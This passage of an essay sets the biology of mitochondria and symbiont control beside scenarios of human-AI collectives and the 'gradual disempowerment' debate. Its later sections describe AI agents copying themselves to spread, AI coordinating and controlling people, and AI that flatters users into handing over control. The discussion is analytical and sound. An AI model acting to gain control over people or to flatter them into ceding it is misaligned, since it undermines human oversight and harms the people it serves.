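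The best evidence in people comes from Quebec. In 1669 a Frenchwoman sailed there to marry, carrying a mitochondrial mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, which leads to vision loss. In *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease* (2017), Emmanuel Milot and colleagues used genealogical records to follow the mutation for 290 years and identified 2,038 carriers. About eight men develop the disease for every woman who does, according to Milot's *The mother's curse, from flies to humans*.

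Male carriers had much lower fitness than female carriers or men without the mutation, mostly because more of them died as infants. If fathers instead of mothers had passed on mitochondria, the mutation's frequency should have fallen by 35.5% per generation, to about 1% of its original level after ten generations, roughly the span of the study. Under maternal inheritance, the researchers predicted a slight rise that was not statistically significant.

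The result concerns one mutation in one population, and the researchers used family trees to infer who carried it. The infant deaths were also unexpected, since doctors had not previously linked them to the mutation. Still, the study shows how little the deaths of sons can affect a gene that passes only through daughters.

### What keeps the conflict in check

Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits competition between them inside the cell. Many organisms keep the father's mitochondria out of the egg or destroy them soon after fertilisation, so the copies in an embryo are usually very similar. Havird and colleagues describe an experiment in which a harmful mitochondrial genome competed with a fruit fly's own. The harmful genome outcompeted the fly's only when the two were distantly related, which suggests that mixing two parents' mitochondria is more dangerous than the occasional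 new mutation. But inheritance from one parent also lets mitochondrial mutations spread even when they harm males.

A bottleneck in the egg line makes the copies within each egg even more alike. In a human embryo, each cell that will later give rise to eggs drops to about 200 mitochondrial genomes or fewer, and the number then rises to about 200,000 in a mature egg. If half of a mother's copies carried a harmful mutation, and an egg failed when at least 70% of its copies carried it, the size of the bottleneck would determine how many eggs failed. With 200 copies picked at random for each egg, nearly all eggs would have between 40% and 60% damaged copies, and selection could not favor some over others. With only ten copies, about 17% of eggs would reach 70% and fail, and another 17% would have 30% or less. The bottleneck therefore concentrates mutations in some eggs, where selection can remove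 them.

Kremer, Golder and colleagues tested this in 161 mice whose ancestors had acquired random mitochondrial mutations (*The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, 2025). They altered either the amount of mitochondrial DNA in the mice's cells or autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts, including mitochondria.

| Mice | Median number of mitochondrial mutations per mouse |
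|---|---|
| Unaltered | 37.5 |
| Less mitochondrial DNA (narrower bottleneck) | 29 |
| More mitochondrial DNA | 58 |
| General autophagy impaired | 74 |
| Targeted removal of damaged mitochondria impaired | 39 |

Kremer and colleagues conclude that a narrow bottleneck strengthens selection and that impaired autophagy weakens it. The mutation counts fit this, but a narrow bottleneck would also lose some rare mutations by chance. A shortage of mutations that change proteins would be a clearer sign of selection, but none of the altered groups differed significantly from the unaltered mice on that measure.

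Selection can also act on whole egg cells. At 20 weeks, a female human fetus has about seven million ovarian follicles, each with an immature egg, and only a few hundred will release one. Havird and colleagues suggest that this loss may remove eggs with poor mitochondria, though nobody knows how much of the loss is related to mitochondria.

In some tissues, healthy mitochondrial DNA replicates more than harmful variants do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication competition drives the selective mtDNA inheritance in Drosophila ovary*, counted individual DNA molecules in fly ovaries. The harmful variant's share fell, but its absolute number did not, because the healthier variant was replicating more often. *Single-molecule mitochondrial DNA imaging reveals heteroplasmy dynamics shaped by developmental bottlenecks* reports that new cells in the developing fly brain had a smaller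 share of mutant copies than the stem cells that produced them. Even in yeast, competition inside the cell sometimes works against damaged DNA. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* found this for some genomes missing a single important gene.

The transfer of genes to the nucleus has probably done the most to limit conflict, because mitochondria can copy their DNA only with enzymes that the nucleus encodes. A mutation in mitochondrial DNA may help that DNA attract more of these enzymes, but it cannot make the enzymes faster.

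Gene transfer to the nucleus need not have evolved to prevent conflict. Sloan, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution*, point out that DNA from broken mitochondria often enters the nucleus, while little moves the other way. Once a nuclear copy of a gene works, the mitochondrial copy can be lost. Havird and colleagues add that a mitochondrial genome without the redundant copy is shorter and may replicate faster. Selfish replication may therefore have removed many of the mitochondrial genes that once made such replication easier.

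Controls in the egg line do not protect the rest of the body. *Selfish mutations promote age-associated erosion of mtDNA integrity in mammals* (Korotkevich, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) reports sequencing of mitochondrial DNA from single liver cells of mice and people. In old mice, certain mutations in the region that controls replication had become far more common within cells than chance could explain. Other mutations on the same DNA molecules, some of them harmful, had increased with them. The most common disease-causing mitochondrial mutation in people also appeared to give its DNA a replication advantage. Mitochondrial competition may therefore contribute to ageing even in animals that pass healthy mitochondria to their young.

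### Conflict or accumulated damage?

Mitochondrial and nuclear genes can be incompatible even when neither is selfish. When biologists cross two populations, the offspring's mitochondria sometimes work poorly because the mitochondrial and nuclear genes did not evolve together. *Mitonuclear coevolution as the genesis of speciation* attributes this to nuclear genes evolving to compensate for slightly harmful mitochondrial mutations, which build up in animals because their mitochondrial DNA mutates quickly and does not recombine. Separate populations accumulate different mutations, so one population's nuclear genes may not compensate for those in the other's mitochondria.

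On this view, neither genome gains at the other's expense, and both would be better off without the damage. Havird and colleagues accept that such mismatches exist but reserve the word "conflict" for cases in which selection pushes mitochondrial and nuclear genes in opposite directions.

Evidence for the repair account is incomplete. *Genomic Signatures of Mitonuclear Coevolution in Mammals* examined one complex of the respiratory chain and did not find the pattern of changes that nuclear compensation should leave, though its method could have missed a few crucial changes. The yeast experiment in *Evolutionary Trajectories are Contingent on Mitonuclear Interactions* began with mismatched hybrids and found signs that evolution had resolved the mismatches, but it did not show whether changes in the nuclear or the mitochondrial genes were responsible.

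Some biologists also doubt that inheritance from one parent evolved to suppress selfish mitochondria. Radzvilavicius argues in *Beyond the "selfish mitochondrion" theory of uniparental inheritance* that it makes selection more efficient in general by changing how mutations are distributed. As with the bottleneck, some offspring get more harmful mutations and others fewer, which gives selection more variation to act on. This would be an advantage even if no mitochondrial gene had ever been selfish.

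The two explanations make different predictions when damaged and normal DNA share a cell. Selfish DNA should increase its share, whereas DNA that is merely damaged should do so only by chance. Many petites pass this test, as does uaDf5. For male sterility in plants, the corresponding evidence is that some male-sterile plants produce more or better seeds. It is less certain how common selfishness is in animals. *Sex-specific aging in animals* describes the evidence for the mother's curse as mixed, while *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* reports that it is widespread in fruit flies.

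### Where a merger leaves conflict

Nuclear and mitochondrial genes both benefit from a healthy daughter, because she can pass on both. A son passes on only nuclear genes, so his health doesn't benefit both equally. Copies of mitochondrial DNA in the same cell all depend on the cell's survival, but each can still gain by replicating more than the others. A merger therefore reduces conflict to the extent that the partners pass on their genes together, and continuing controls have to contain any remaining conflict.

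Rainey and Hochberg remark that earlier transitions produced more stable forms of life. The eukaryotic cell fits that pattern, but its stability has to be maintained in every generation by excluding most of the father's mitochondria, passing the mother's through a bottleneck and selecting against defective ones. Harmful mitochondrial DNA can still spread when selection between organisms weakens, as in small yeast populations.

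An AI-run collective could face similar competition among its parts. In the kind of firm Schönfeldt envisages, where AI agents copy themselves, an agent that is good at getting copied might spread even if it makes the firm less profitable. Starting each new branch with copies of a single, well-tested agent would limit this, much as the mitochondrial bottleneck does in the female germline.

If people were in the mitochondria's position, a collective might stay stable by applying the same controls to them, deciding which members could have children and getting rid of those who worked badly.

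## How hosts control their symbionts

The nucleus can limit competition among mitochondria because its genes encode the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA. This is a form of host control, a host's power over its symbionts' numbers, reproduction, supplies or activity. A host can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a host that digests surplus bacteria limits their numbers, but the remaining bacteria may divide as fast as before.

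### Weevils that confine and digest their bacteria

The cereal weevil *Sitophilus oryzae* is a beetle that grows up inside a grain of wheat or rice. Grain contains little tyrosine, an amino acid the weevil needs to harden its exoskeleton. The bacterium *Sodalis pierantonius* makes up the shortage. It lives in weevil cells called bacteriocytes, where it grows into giant filaments instead of dividing normally.

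Login and colleagues (2011), in *Antimicrobial peptides keep insect endosymbionts under control*, traced this growth to coleoptericin-A (ColA), a peptide, or short chain of amino acids. Insects normally use such peptides against infections. When the researchers silenced the ColA gene in weevil larvae, the bacteria became smaller, escaped from the bacteriocytes and spread into other tissues. The review *Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts* explains that the bacteria had started dividing again, and that ColA enters the bacteria and binds to GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold. *Escherichia coli* with a faulty GroEL gene also grows into giant cells, so ColA probably blocks division by acting on this protein.

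Adult weevils also control the number of bacteria in their gut. Galvão Ferrarini, Vallier and colleagues (2023) reported in *Coordination of host and endosymbiont gene expression governs endosymbiont growth and elimination* that the bacteria multiply about fivefold in the first days of adulthood, while the exoskeleton is hardening, and that the weevil then destroys them all within about a week. Vigneron, Masson and colleagues (2014) found in *Insects Recycle Endosymbionts when the Benefit Is Over* that the weevil does this through apoptosis and autophagy, digesting the bacteria and reusing their material. They concluded that weevils adjust their bacteria to their needs, and suggested that a build-up of DOPA, a substance made from tyrosine, triggers the digestion.

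Later experiments suggest that the weevil has less control than this. In *Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation*, Dell'Aglio, Lacotte and colleagues (2023) found that the bacteria multiplied when the young adult began eating carbohydrates. Antibiotics largely prevented the increase, but treated weevils on a whole-wheat diet still hardened normally and had as many offspring as untreated ones. When the researchers starved young adults for two days after their first meal, 30% of those with bacteria died, but starvation caused no extra deaths among those without bacteria. DOPA rose while the weevils were digesting the bacteria, not before, so it is probably not the signal that starts the digestion.

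The weevil ends the growth of its bacteria but may be unable to prevent it. Dell'Aglio and colleagues suggest that the weevil cannot stop the bacteria from using its food at this stage, though the extra bacteria might have an unmeasured benefit. The partnership is less than 30,000 years old, and *Sodalis* still has a large genome with working genes for invading cells.

### Peptides that sterilise bacteria

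Peas and some other legumes permanently sterilise the rhizobia that fix nitrogen for them. In the nodules of *Medicago truncatula*, the bacteria grow to five to ten times their normal length and copy their DNA repeatedly without dividing. They can never live in the soil again. According to *Antagonism within mutualism* (Eaker, Rowe and Friesen, 2025), the plant causes these changes with small proteins called NCR peptides and has genes for more than 700 of them.

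Willem Van de Velde and colleagues demonstrated the peptides' role in 2010. Maróti and Kondorosi (2014) recount in *Nitrogen-fixing Rhizobium-legume symbiosis* that blocking delivery of the peptides to the bacteria prevented the transformation. *Molecular Weapons Contribute to Intracellular Rhizobia Accommodation Within Legume Host Cell* reports that adding synthetic peptides to cultured bacteria produced features of the transformation, as did adding peptide genes to legumes that normally lack them.

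Researchers attached a chemical tag to one peptide, NCR247, added it to bacteria and identified the proteins it bound to. One was FtsZ, which forms a ring where a bacterium is about to divide, and the peptide disrupted the new wall that normally grows there. NCR247 also bound to the bacteria's ribosomes and slowed protein production. The plant can therefore use a single peptide to control both the reproduction and the activity of its bacteria.

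The plant may also control when the bacteria are active. At least 45 of its peptide genes follow a daily rhythm, with most activity in the evening and at night. Eaker and colleagues suggest that this rhythm coordinates nitrogen fixation with the plant's sugar stores, but the only evidence so far is the timing of the genes' activity.

Some rhizobia resist by making enzymes that cut up the peptides. This weakens the plant's control but does not necessarily harm the plant. In one wild population, researchers made 60 comparisons of how a gene for such an enzyme affected the fitness of plants and bacteria. The effect was neutral in 41, positive in 15 and negative in four. Eaker and colleagues favour the idea of a "working balance", in which too little peptide lets the bacteria exploit the plant and too much destroys the bacteria.

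### Algae on short rations

*Paramecium bursaria* changes how many algae it carries as the light changes. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew hosts with and without algae at several light levels, and also grew the algae alone.

| Light | Algae per host | Algae grown alone | Effect of the algae on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
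| None | Fewer than in dim light | Fewest | Harmful |
| Dim | Most | More | No benefit |
| Bright | Fewest | Most | Beneficial |

Algae grown alone did best in bright light, so Lowe and colleagues infer that the host, rather than the light, was limiting their numbers. Each alga makes more sugar in bright light, so the host needs fewer of them and can use less nitrogen to feed them. In the dark, the host probably digests some.

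The host may also keep its algae short of nitrogen. At every light level, algae inside hosts used light less efficiently than algae grown alone, a typical sign of poor nutrition. But the researchers did not measure the nitrogen passing between the partners, and biologists have not confirmed which nitrogen compound the host provides. Sørensen and colleagues note that the algae release an estimated 57% of the carbon they fix to the host.

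There is firmer evidence that legumes control their symbionts through supplies. They can cut off failing nodules, and they can also make rhizobia depend on them for basic nutrients. Rhizobia living in nodules largely stop making a group of amino acids that they make when free-living, and have to get them from the plant. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, remark that such bacteria behave more like ammonia-producing organelles than like organisms pursuing their own fitness.

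### How the nucleus controls mitochondria

Human cells have all four powers over their mitochondria. A mitochondrion divides when DRP1, a protein encoded by a nuclear gene, forms a ring around it and tightens. In cells with defective DRP1, mitochondria keep fusing but rarely divide, so they grow into long, tangled networks. Human mitochondrial DNA has no gene for dividing the mitochondrion.

Mitochondria import nearly all their proteins, and nuclear genes control the organelles' supplies and activity through these imports. Only about 15% of mitochondrial proteins take part in energy metabolism, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*, so the nucleus also provides for most of the organelle's upkeep. Cells control the number of mitochondria by digesting some of them, much as weevils digest their symbiotic bacteria. Developing human red blood cells remove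 all of their mitochondria.

### Does the controlled partner gain?

Few researchers compare how well a symbiont reproduces inside and outside its host. Garcia and Gerardo complain that researchers instead assume that hosts provide food and shelter from competitors and predators. But symbionts often compete with other strains inside a host, and the host's immune system can kill them much as a predator would. Ten years after Garcia and Gerardo's paper, Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024) found in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* that biologists still often assumed that symbionts benefit.

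The bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, which lives in the light organs of bobtail squid, is one of the few symbionts known to benefit from the symbiosis. Garcia and Gerardo describe an experiment in which strains common in wild squid grew well in squid and in filtered seawater but declined in unfiltered seawater, probably because it contained predators and competitors. Squid expel about 95% of their bacteria every day, and the free-living population is larger where squid live.

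The filtered seawater misrepresented life outside the host, and the medium in the *Paramecium* experiment may have done the same. Lowe and colleagues found no light level at which the algae did better inside a host, but they grew the free algae without predators. They acknowledge that predators or parasites in a real pond might make a host more valuable to its algae.

Whether a symbiont benefits depends partly on whether one counts the individual or its lineage. A rhizobium sterilised by its host plant leaves no descendants, so it gains no fitness itself. But suppose a single bacterium founds a nodule and has a million descendants there. If the plant sterilises 900,000 of them and the rest return to the soil, the founder's lineage has still grown from one bacterium to 100,000. Similarly, *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally?* explains that a weevil digests the bacteria in its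 gut but spares those in its ovaries. The bacterial lineage therefore continues through the eggs.

Symbiosis can also affect a symbiont's free-living relatives. Squid add new members to the free-living *Vibrio* population every day, whereas free-living relatives of an inherited symbiont such as *Buchnera* get nothing from its success. Garcia and Gerardo compare some symbionts to cattle, which become more numerous through ranching but mostly die before they can reproduce, and conclude that cattle get no fitness benefit. This is true of a calf that is slaughtered, but the domestic lineage now has over a billion members, while its wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

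### Containing a partner without controlling it

A host can enclose a symbiont and still have little control over it. *Wolbachia* lives inside insect cells, yet some strains kill their host's sons or turn them into females. On the Samoan islands where a butterfly gene suppressed the male-killing, the host regained some control over bacteria that were already inside its cells.

Algae in another pond organism, *Tetrahymena utriculariae*, may also exploit the cell around them. *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis* (2025) reports that hosts with algae grew more slowly than hosts without them when oxygen and food were plentiful. The algae had less chlorophyll, and many of their photosynthesis genes were less active, which suggests that they were living partly on the host's nutrients. Lowe and colleagues instead interpreted poor photosynthesis by the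 algae in *Paramecium* as a sign that the host was underfeeding them. Poor photosynthesis alone cannot show which partner is exploiting the other, so researchers would need to measure what passes between them.

Even mitochondria can trigger the death of the cell that contains them. When a cell is badly damaged, holes open in the outer membranes of its mitochondria, and a protein called cytochrome c leaks out and activates enzymes that take the cell apart. This is a common route to apoptosis.

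Apoptosis starts at the mitochondrion, but mitochondrial genes do not control it. Nuclear genes encode the proteins that make holes in the mitochondrion's outer membrane, the cytochrome c that escapes through them, and the enzymes that then break down the cell. In 1993 Michael Jacobson and colleagues found that human cells without any mitochondrial DNA could still die by apoptosis.

### Was the mitochondrion's ancestor farmed?

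István Zachar and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the host controlled the mitochondrion's ancestor from the beginning by farming it. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* mentions their model, in which a predatory cell swallows bacteria but keeps some alive to digest later. The bacteria don't have to do anything useful in the meantime.

Cells that farm their prey outgrow cells that eat it all at once only if food is sometimes scarce. Suppose that cells which eat all their prey at once double their numbers in a good season and fall to 40% in a bad one. Farmers leave some prey uneaten, so they multiply by only 1.8 in a good season but fall only to 70% in a bad one. After one season of each kind, the first population is 0.8 times its original size and the farmers' population is 1.26 times its original size. If every season were good, the farmers would grow more slowly than the other cells.

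*The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* (2025) reports that *Paramecium* continually digests some of its symbiotic algae, even in the light with other food available, and digests more when it is starved or in the dark. This shows that a cell can keep a population of symbionts while eating some of them. The finding may not apply to the mitochondrion's first host, because *Paramecium* is a modern eukaryote that already has mitochondria and is good at swallowing prey, and it is uncertain whether that first host could swallow anything.

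Rival accounts give the bacterium a stronger position. *Breath-giving cooperation* describes a "bribe", in which a photosynthetic bacterium avoided digestion by feeding its host during the day. In another version, the bacterium leaked ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, to a starving host. The bacterium could also have been a parasite that took ATP from the host, as the bacteria that cause typhus do now, but then the flow of ATP must later have reversed. The hydrogen hypothesis starts with trade and needs neither a predator nor a parasite. None of these accounts has decisive evidence, so the mitochondrion's present lack of control is a poor guide to how the partnership began.

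### A test for control

To test which partner is in control, researchers change one while keeping the two together, see whether the other's reproduction or activity changes, and then do the reverse. The host, for example, controls its symbiont if changes in the host alter the symbiont's reproduction and activity, but changes in the symbiont don't alter the host's. This is a better test than comparing the partners' size, position or dependence, none of which shows which one is in control. Minter and colleagues concluded from their five strains of *Paramecium* that the host is more likely than its algae to evolve dependence, even though the host appears to be in control.

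Breeding experiments can show which partner controls a trait without damaging either one. Dell'Aglio and colleagues cite crosses between weevil strains which showed that the host's genes determine how many bacteria a weevil carries. When Weeks and colleagues crossed fruit flies, by contrast, the number of eggs depended on the flies' *Wolbachia* bacteria and not on their own genes.

The test is harder to interpret when one partner is damaged. The missing letter in *Buchnera*'s DNA can leave an aphid almost sterile after a hot afternoon, but the aphid's dependence on *Buchnera* doesn't show that *Buchnera* controls it. Evidence of control would be stronger if one partner could both raise and lower the other's reproduction or activity while both remained healthy.

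Few partnerships would turn out to be completely one-sided. Nuclear genes determine when mitochondria divide and supply most of their components, but a mutation in mitochondrial DNA can still make a male fruit fly sterile. The four powers also need separate tests, because a weevil that can stop its bacteria from dividing while it is a larva may be unable to stop them from multiplying after its first adult meal.

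## Whether humans would be the host or the organelle

The argument that people could become parts of AI-run collectives ends with the premises that control becomes concentrated in one partner and that this partner is the AI. Mitochondria show that such concentration can happen, since genes in the host cell's nucleus control most of what they do. It is less obvious that AI would be the controlling partner, because today people make AI and can switch it off.

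### Who takes command in a merger

In the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the bacterium's descendants. Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a merger will end up in control. Selection would favour the composites that left the most descendants, regardless of which part had made the other. If human-AI composites coordinated by AI did better than those coordinated by people, people could become "essential but subordinate".

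The argument shows that having built AI would not secure people's position, but it gives no reason to expect AI to take command. It applies only once selection acts on human-AI composites, and nobody has observed such selection. Biologists also don't know which partner started the merger that produced eukaryotic cells. That partner lost control if the bacterium invaded its host, but kept it if a predatory host swallowed the bacterium.

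The archaeon's lineage did not dominate completely either. Eukaryotes have bacterial-type membrane lipids, and a nucleus, like a mitochondrion, cannot live outside its cell. Schönfeldt warns that people and AI agents could both lose autonomy in a merger. An AI at the centre of a human-AI composite might run people's lives without being free to leave.

For now, people's role is closer to that of the nucleus. They build AI systems, supply the electricity, and decide how many copies to run and when to retire old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but later retired it at a time the company chose.

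AI depends on people, as Rainey noted in 2023, but this only weakly protects them, because a partner can control what it depends on. Human cells, for example, control their mitochondria but cannot live without them. Most people also lack the power to retire a model, which belongs to a few companies and governments.

### Five questions hidden in "host"

People who ask whether humans would be the host usually want to know which partner would contain, feed, copy and coordinate the other, and which could replace the other.

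In a human cell, most of the answers identify the cell as the host. It contains its mitochondria, copies them and coordinates their work, although each feeds the other, since mitochondria supply most of the cell's usable energy. In the *Riftia* tubeworm the answers conflict, because the bacteria live inside the worm but feed it and can reproduce without it. Knowing which partner is inside the other therefore doesn't answer the other four questions.

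The answers for people and AI depend on the arrangement.

| | A person with an assistant | A company whose managers are AI agents | A largely automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contains the other? | Neither; the AI runs in a distant data centre | Neither; both belong to the company | The economy surrounds people |
| Who feeds the other? | The user, an employer or advertisers pay for the AI | Customers and investors pay for both; agents set wages | Machines supply people |
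| Who copies the other? | The developer copies the AI; nobody copies the person | Owners or agents copy agents; the company hires people | Machines build machines; people have children |
| Who coordinates the other? | Usually the person | The agents, within limits set by the owners | Mostly AI |
| Who can replace the other? | The person can switch assistants; the developer can find other customers | Agents can replace workers; owners can replace agents | The economy can do without people, who cannot do without it |

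A person using an AI assistant most resembles a host, although the person doesn't contain the AI, because the person sets the task and can ignore the answer. But people could keep giving the instructions while losing influence over the results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams' work expressed different values from the work of unaided people but won out because the teams were more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while a person still nominally directed each piece of it.

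In a company that uses AI agents, whether humans would be the host or the organelle depends on which humans one considers. Suppose a delivery firm has agents that set prices, plan routes and hire drivers. A driver takes orders from the agents and can lose a job because of them, but a shareholder with enough votes can replace them with a competitor's product. The best test of control, which is to change one partner and watch the other, would show that the agents control the driver but are still controlled by the owners.

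In the automated economy, people would live among machines that grew their food, ran their hospitals and repaired one another. AI would have the stronger position on nearly every question in the table except copying, since people would still have children without its help. People would be more like animals in a well-run park than organelles. They would also be in more danger than an organelle, because the economy could run without them.

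One person could be in all three arrangements on the same day by using an assistant, driving for the delivery firm and buying food from the automated economy. The premise that control concentrates in one partner fits only the automated economy well. In that arrangement, people might be neither host nor organelle, because nothing would depend on them.

### Why mitochondria still have genes

Natural selection keeps an organelle only while its cell does better with it. The same is true of the organelle's genes, and biologists have long wondered why mitochondria still have any genes when nearly all of their original ones have moved to the nucleus or disappeared.

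In 1993 the biochemist John Allen proposed that mitochondria keep certain genes because they need to control them locally. The respiratory chain passes electrons from one group of proteins to the next. If one group is in short supply, electrons back up and react with oxygen to form molecules that damage the cell, so the mitochondrion quickly needs more of the scarce protein. If the gene is in the mitochondrion, the backed-up electrons can trigger its activity, a form of regulation called redox control. With the gene in the nucleus, the cell would have to send the protein to hundreds of mitochondria, most of which might not need it. All 13 proteins made inside human mitochondria are part of the machinery of respiration, which fits the hypothesis.

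A rival explanation is that these proteins are hard to deliver. Most of them repel water and sit deep in a membrane, so they move poorly through the cell's watery interior. In 2015, Björkholm and colleagues had human cells make such proteins outside the mitochondria, and many went to the wrong membranes. In legumes, one of these genes has moved to the nucleus. Daniel Daley and colleagues found in 2002 that the old mitochondrial version of the protein could not enter mitochondria from outside, but changing two of its amino acids helped it get in.

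Another obstacle is the genetic code. One three-letter DNA sequence codes for an amino acid in animal mitochondria but signals a stop in the nucleus, so a gene moved to the nucleus would produce a broken protein. This may explain why transfer stopped in animals, but it doesn't explain why plant mitochondria, which use the standard code, still have genes. In 2016, Iain Johnston and Ben Williams compared more than 2,000 mitochondrial genomes and found that genes were more likely to remain if their proteins repelled water or had a central position in the respiratory machinery, so both Allen's explanation and the delivery explanation may be partly right.

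Each explanation suggests a different reason people might keep some jobs in an AI-run collective. If Allen's applies, they might keep work that needs an immediate response on the spot, such as calming a frightened patient. If the delivery problem applies, they might keep work that is hard to supply from a distance. But a cell has one nucleus, whereas developers can copy an AI into every hospital ward. A robot beside the bed could respond as quickly as a nurse, so the need for local control would protect people's jobs less than it may have protected mitochondrial genes. People who kept only the jobs AI could not yet do would be part of what Licklider called "humanly extended machines", and would lose those jobs as AI improved.

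### A cell that lost its mitochondria

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the low-oxygen guts of chinchillas, seems to have lost its mitochondria entirely. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported the loss in 2016.

Biologists had been wrong about such cases before. Several organisms that seemed to have no mitochondria, including the gut parasite *Giardia*, turned out to have tiny remnants of them. The remnants have no DNA and do not use oxygen. Cells that no longer needed mitochondria for respiration had kept these remnants because they help to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many essential proteins need.

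Karnkowska and colleagues sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides* and found none of the genes that even remnant mitochondria need, such as those for importing proteins. The organism makes iron-sulphur clusters with a system its ancestors acquired from bacteria, and it gets energy by breaking down food without oxygen. Researchers can overlook genes that have changed beyond recognition, but they are less likely to overlook a whole set. In 2023 Lukáš Novák and colleagues reported the same loss in two related species.

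A more distant relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has both the bacterial system and a reduced mitochondrion, which suggests that the replacement came before the organelle disappeared. A component can therefore lose its main job, survive for a long time because it does a minor one, and disappear once something else can do that too. In an AI-run collective, the minor job might be signing documents that the law requires a human to sign.

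Unlike a redundant organelle, people might still be able to live outside the collective if they had kept enough land, equipment and skills. They can also foresee redundancy and make laws to protect themselves, so their survival need not depend only on being useful.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Citizens influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply by being necessary as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation fits human interests mostly because people are useful to it in this way.

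In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. People therefore have money to spend mainly because they do useful work, and firms make what people want because people have money. If AI did most of the work, wages would dwindle and firms would have less reason to please human customers. A firm that insisted on close human supervision could lose its market to one that did not.

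Governments might change for similar reasons. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave much the same way. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that relied on machines instead would no longer face that restraint.

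Culture comes closest to symbiosis. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas that spread by helping the people who hold them to mutualists, and ideas that spread by exploiting people to parasites. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, much as a strictly inherited symbiont dies out with its hosts. AI gives ideas a way to spread without human hosts.

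Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney" as a mild example. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its remarks online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. If the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 2%, their income doubles, and cheap manufactured goods may make life comfortable. But if the price of land also rises a hundredfold, they can buy only a fiftieth as much land as before.

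### Would owning the machines be enough?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes the economic step in the argument that humans would gradually lose power. If people own the machines, they receive the profits even when wages disappear. If AI systems earned wages, competition among copies might keep those wages low, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, but he doubts that everyone would lose power, because the leaders of a few states and companies would have to give up control even though truthful AI could warn them.

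Davidson finds the argument more convincing when it involves either power concentrating in a few people or misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue what people want. Davidson roughly guesses that if alignment were solved, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also worked out a version that he found more convincing than expected, in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and people come to see handing over control as harmless or even admirable.

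Kulveit and colleagues had already considered redistribution. They point out that if people lived on AI profits handed out by the state, they would depend on the state for income while it no longer needed their taxes. Redistribution meant to make up for people's lost economic power could therefore reduce their political power.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also doubts that ownership would be enough. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he noted that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings once owned everything but became figureheads. These examples only partly fit, because some landowners grew rich from coal and city rents, and English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a forced exile rather than gradually. Duvenaud concedes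 that people might keep collecting a small share of the proceeds forever.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that societies rarely move towards disaster without opposition. People might fight over AI well before it could replace them, merely because they expect it to.

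The complaint is fair but incomplete, because resistance can fail. Duvenaud expects voters to elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, and expects those politicians to fail because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. This prediction assumes that countries cannot agree to slow down together.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the separate difficulty that the argument needs an accurate estimate of how well institutions serve people now. If they already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but the institutions are also less able to correct their mistakes.

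*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for companies run by AI against the charge that it would speed up human disempowerment. The paper argues that the gains from automation will go to someone whatever form companies take, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would remain effective once people had become unnecessary.

Pensions are some evidence that people who produce little for the market might still be supported. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because retired people vote. However, the workers who pay for pensions have ageing parents and expect to retire one day, and AI would have neither motive. Oil states give mixed evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, while Qatar's citizens are rich but have little say over their government.

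Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them brutally. The owners had a reason to keep a workforce, but often no reason to let it be free or happy. Similarly, people's usefulness to an AI-run collective would be better evidence that they would survive in it than that they would live well.

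### What a component has to lose

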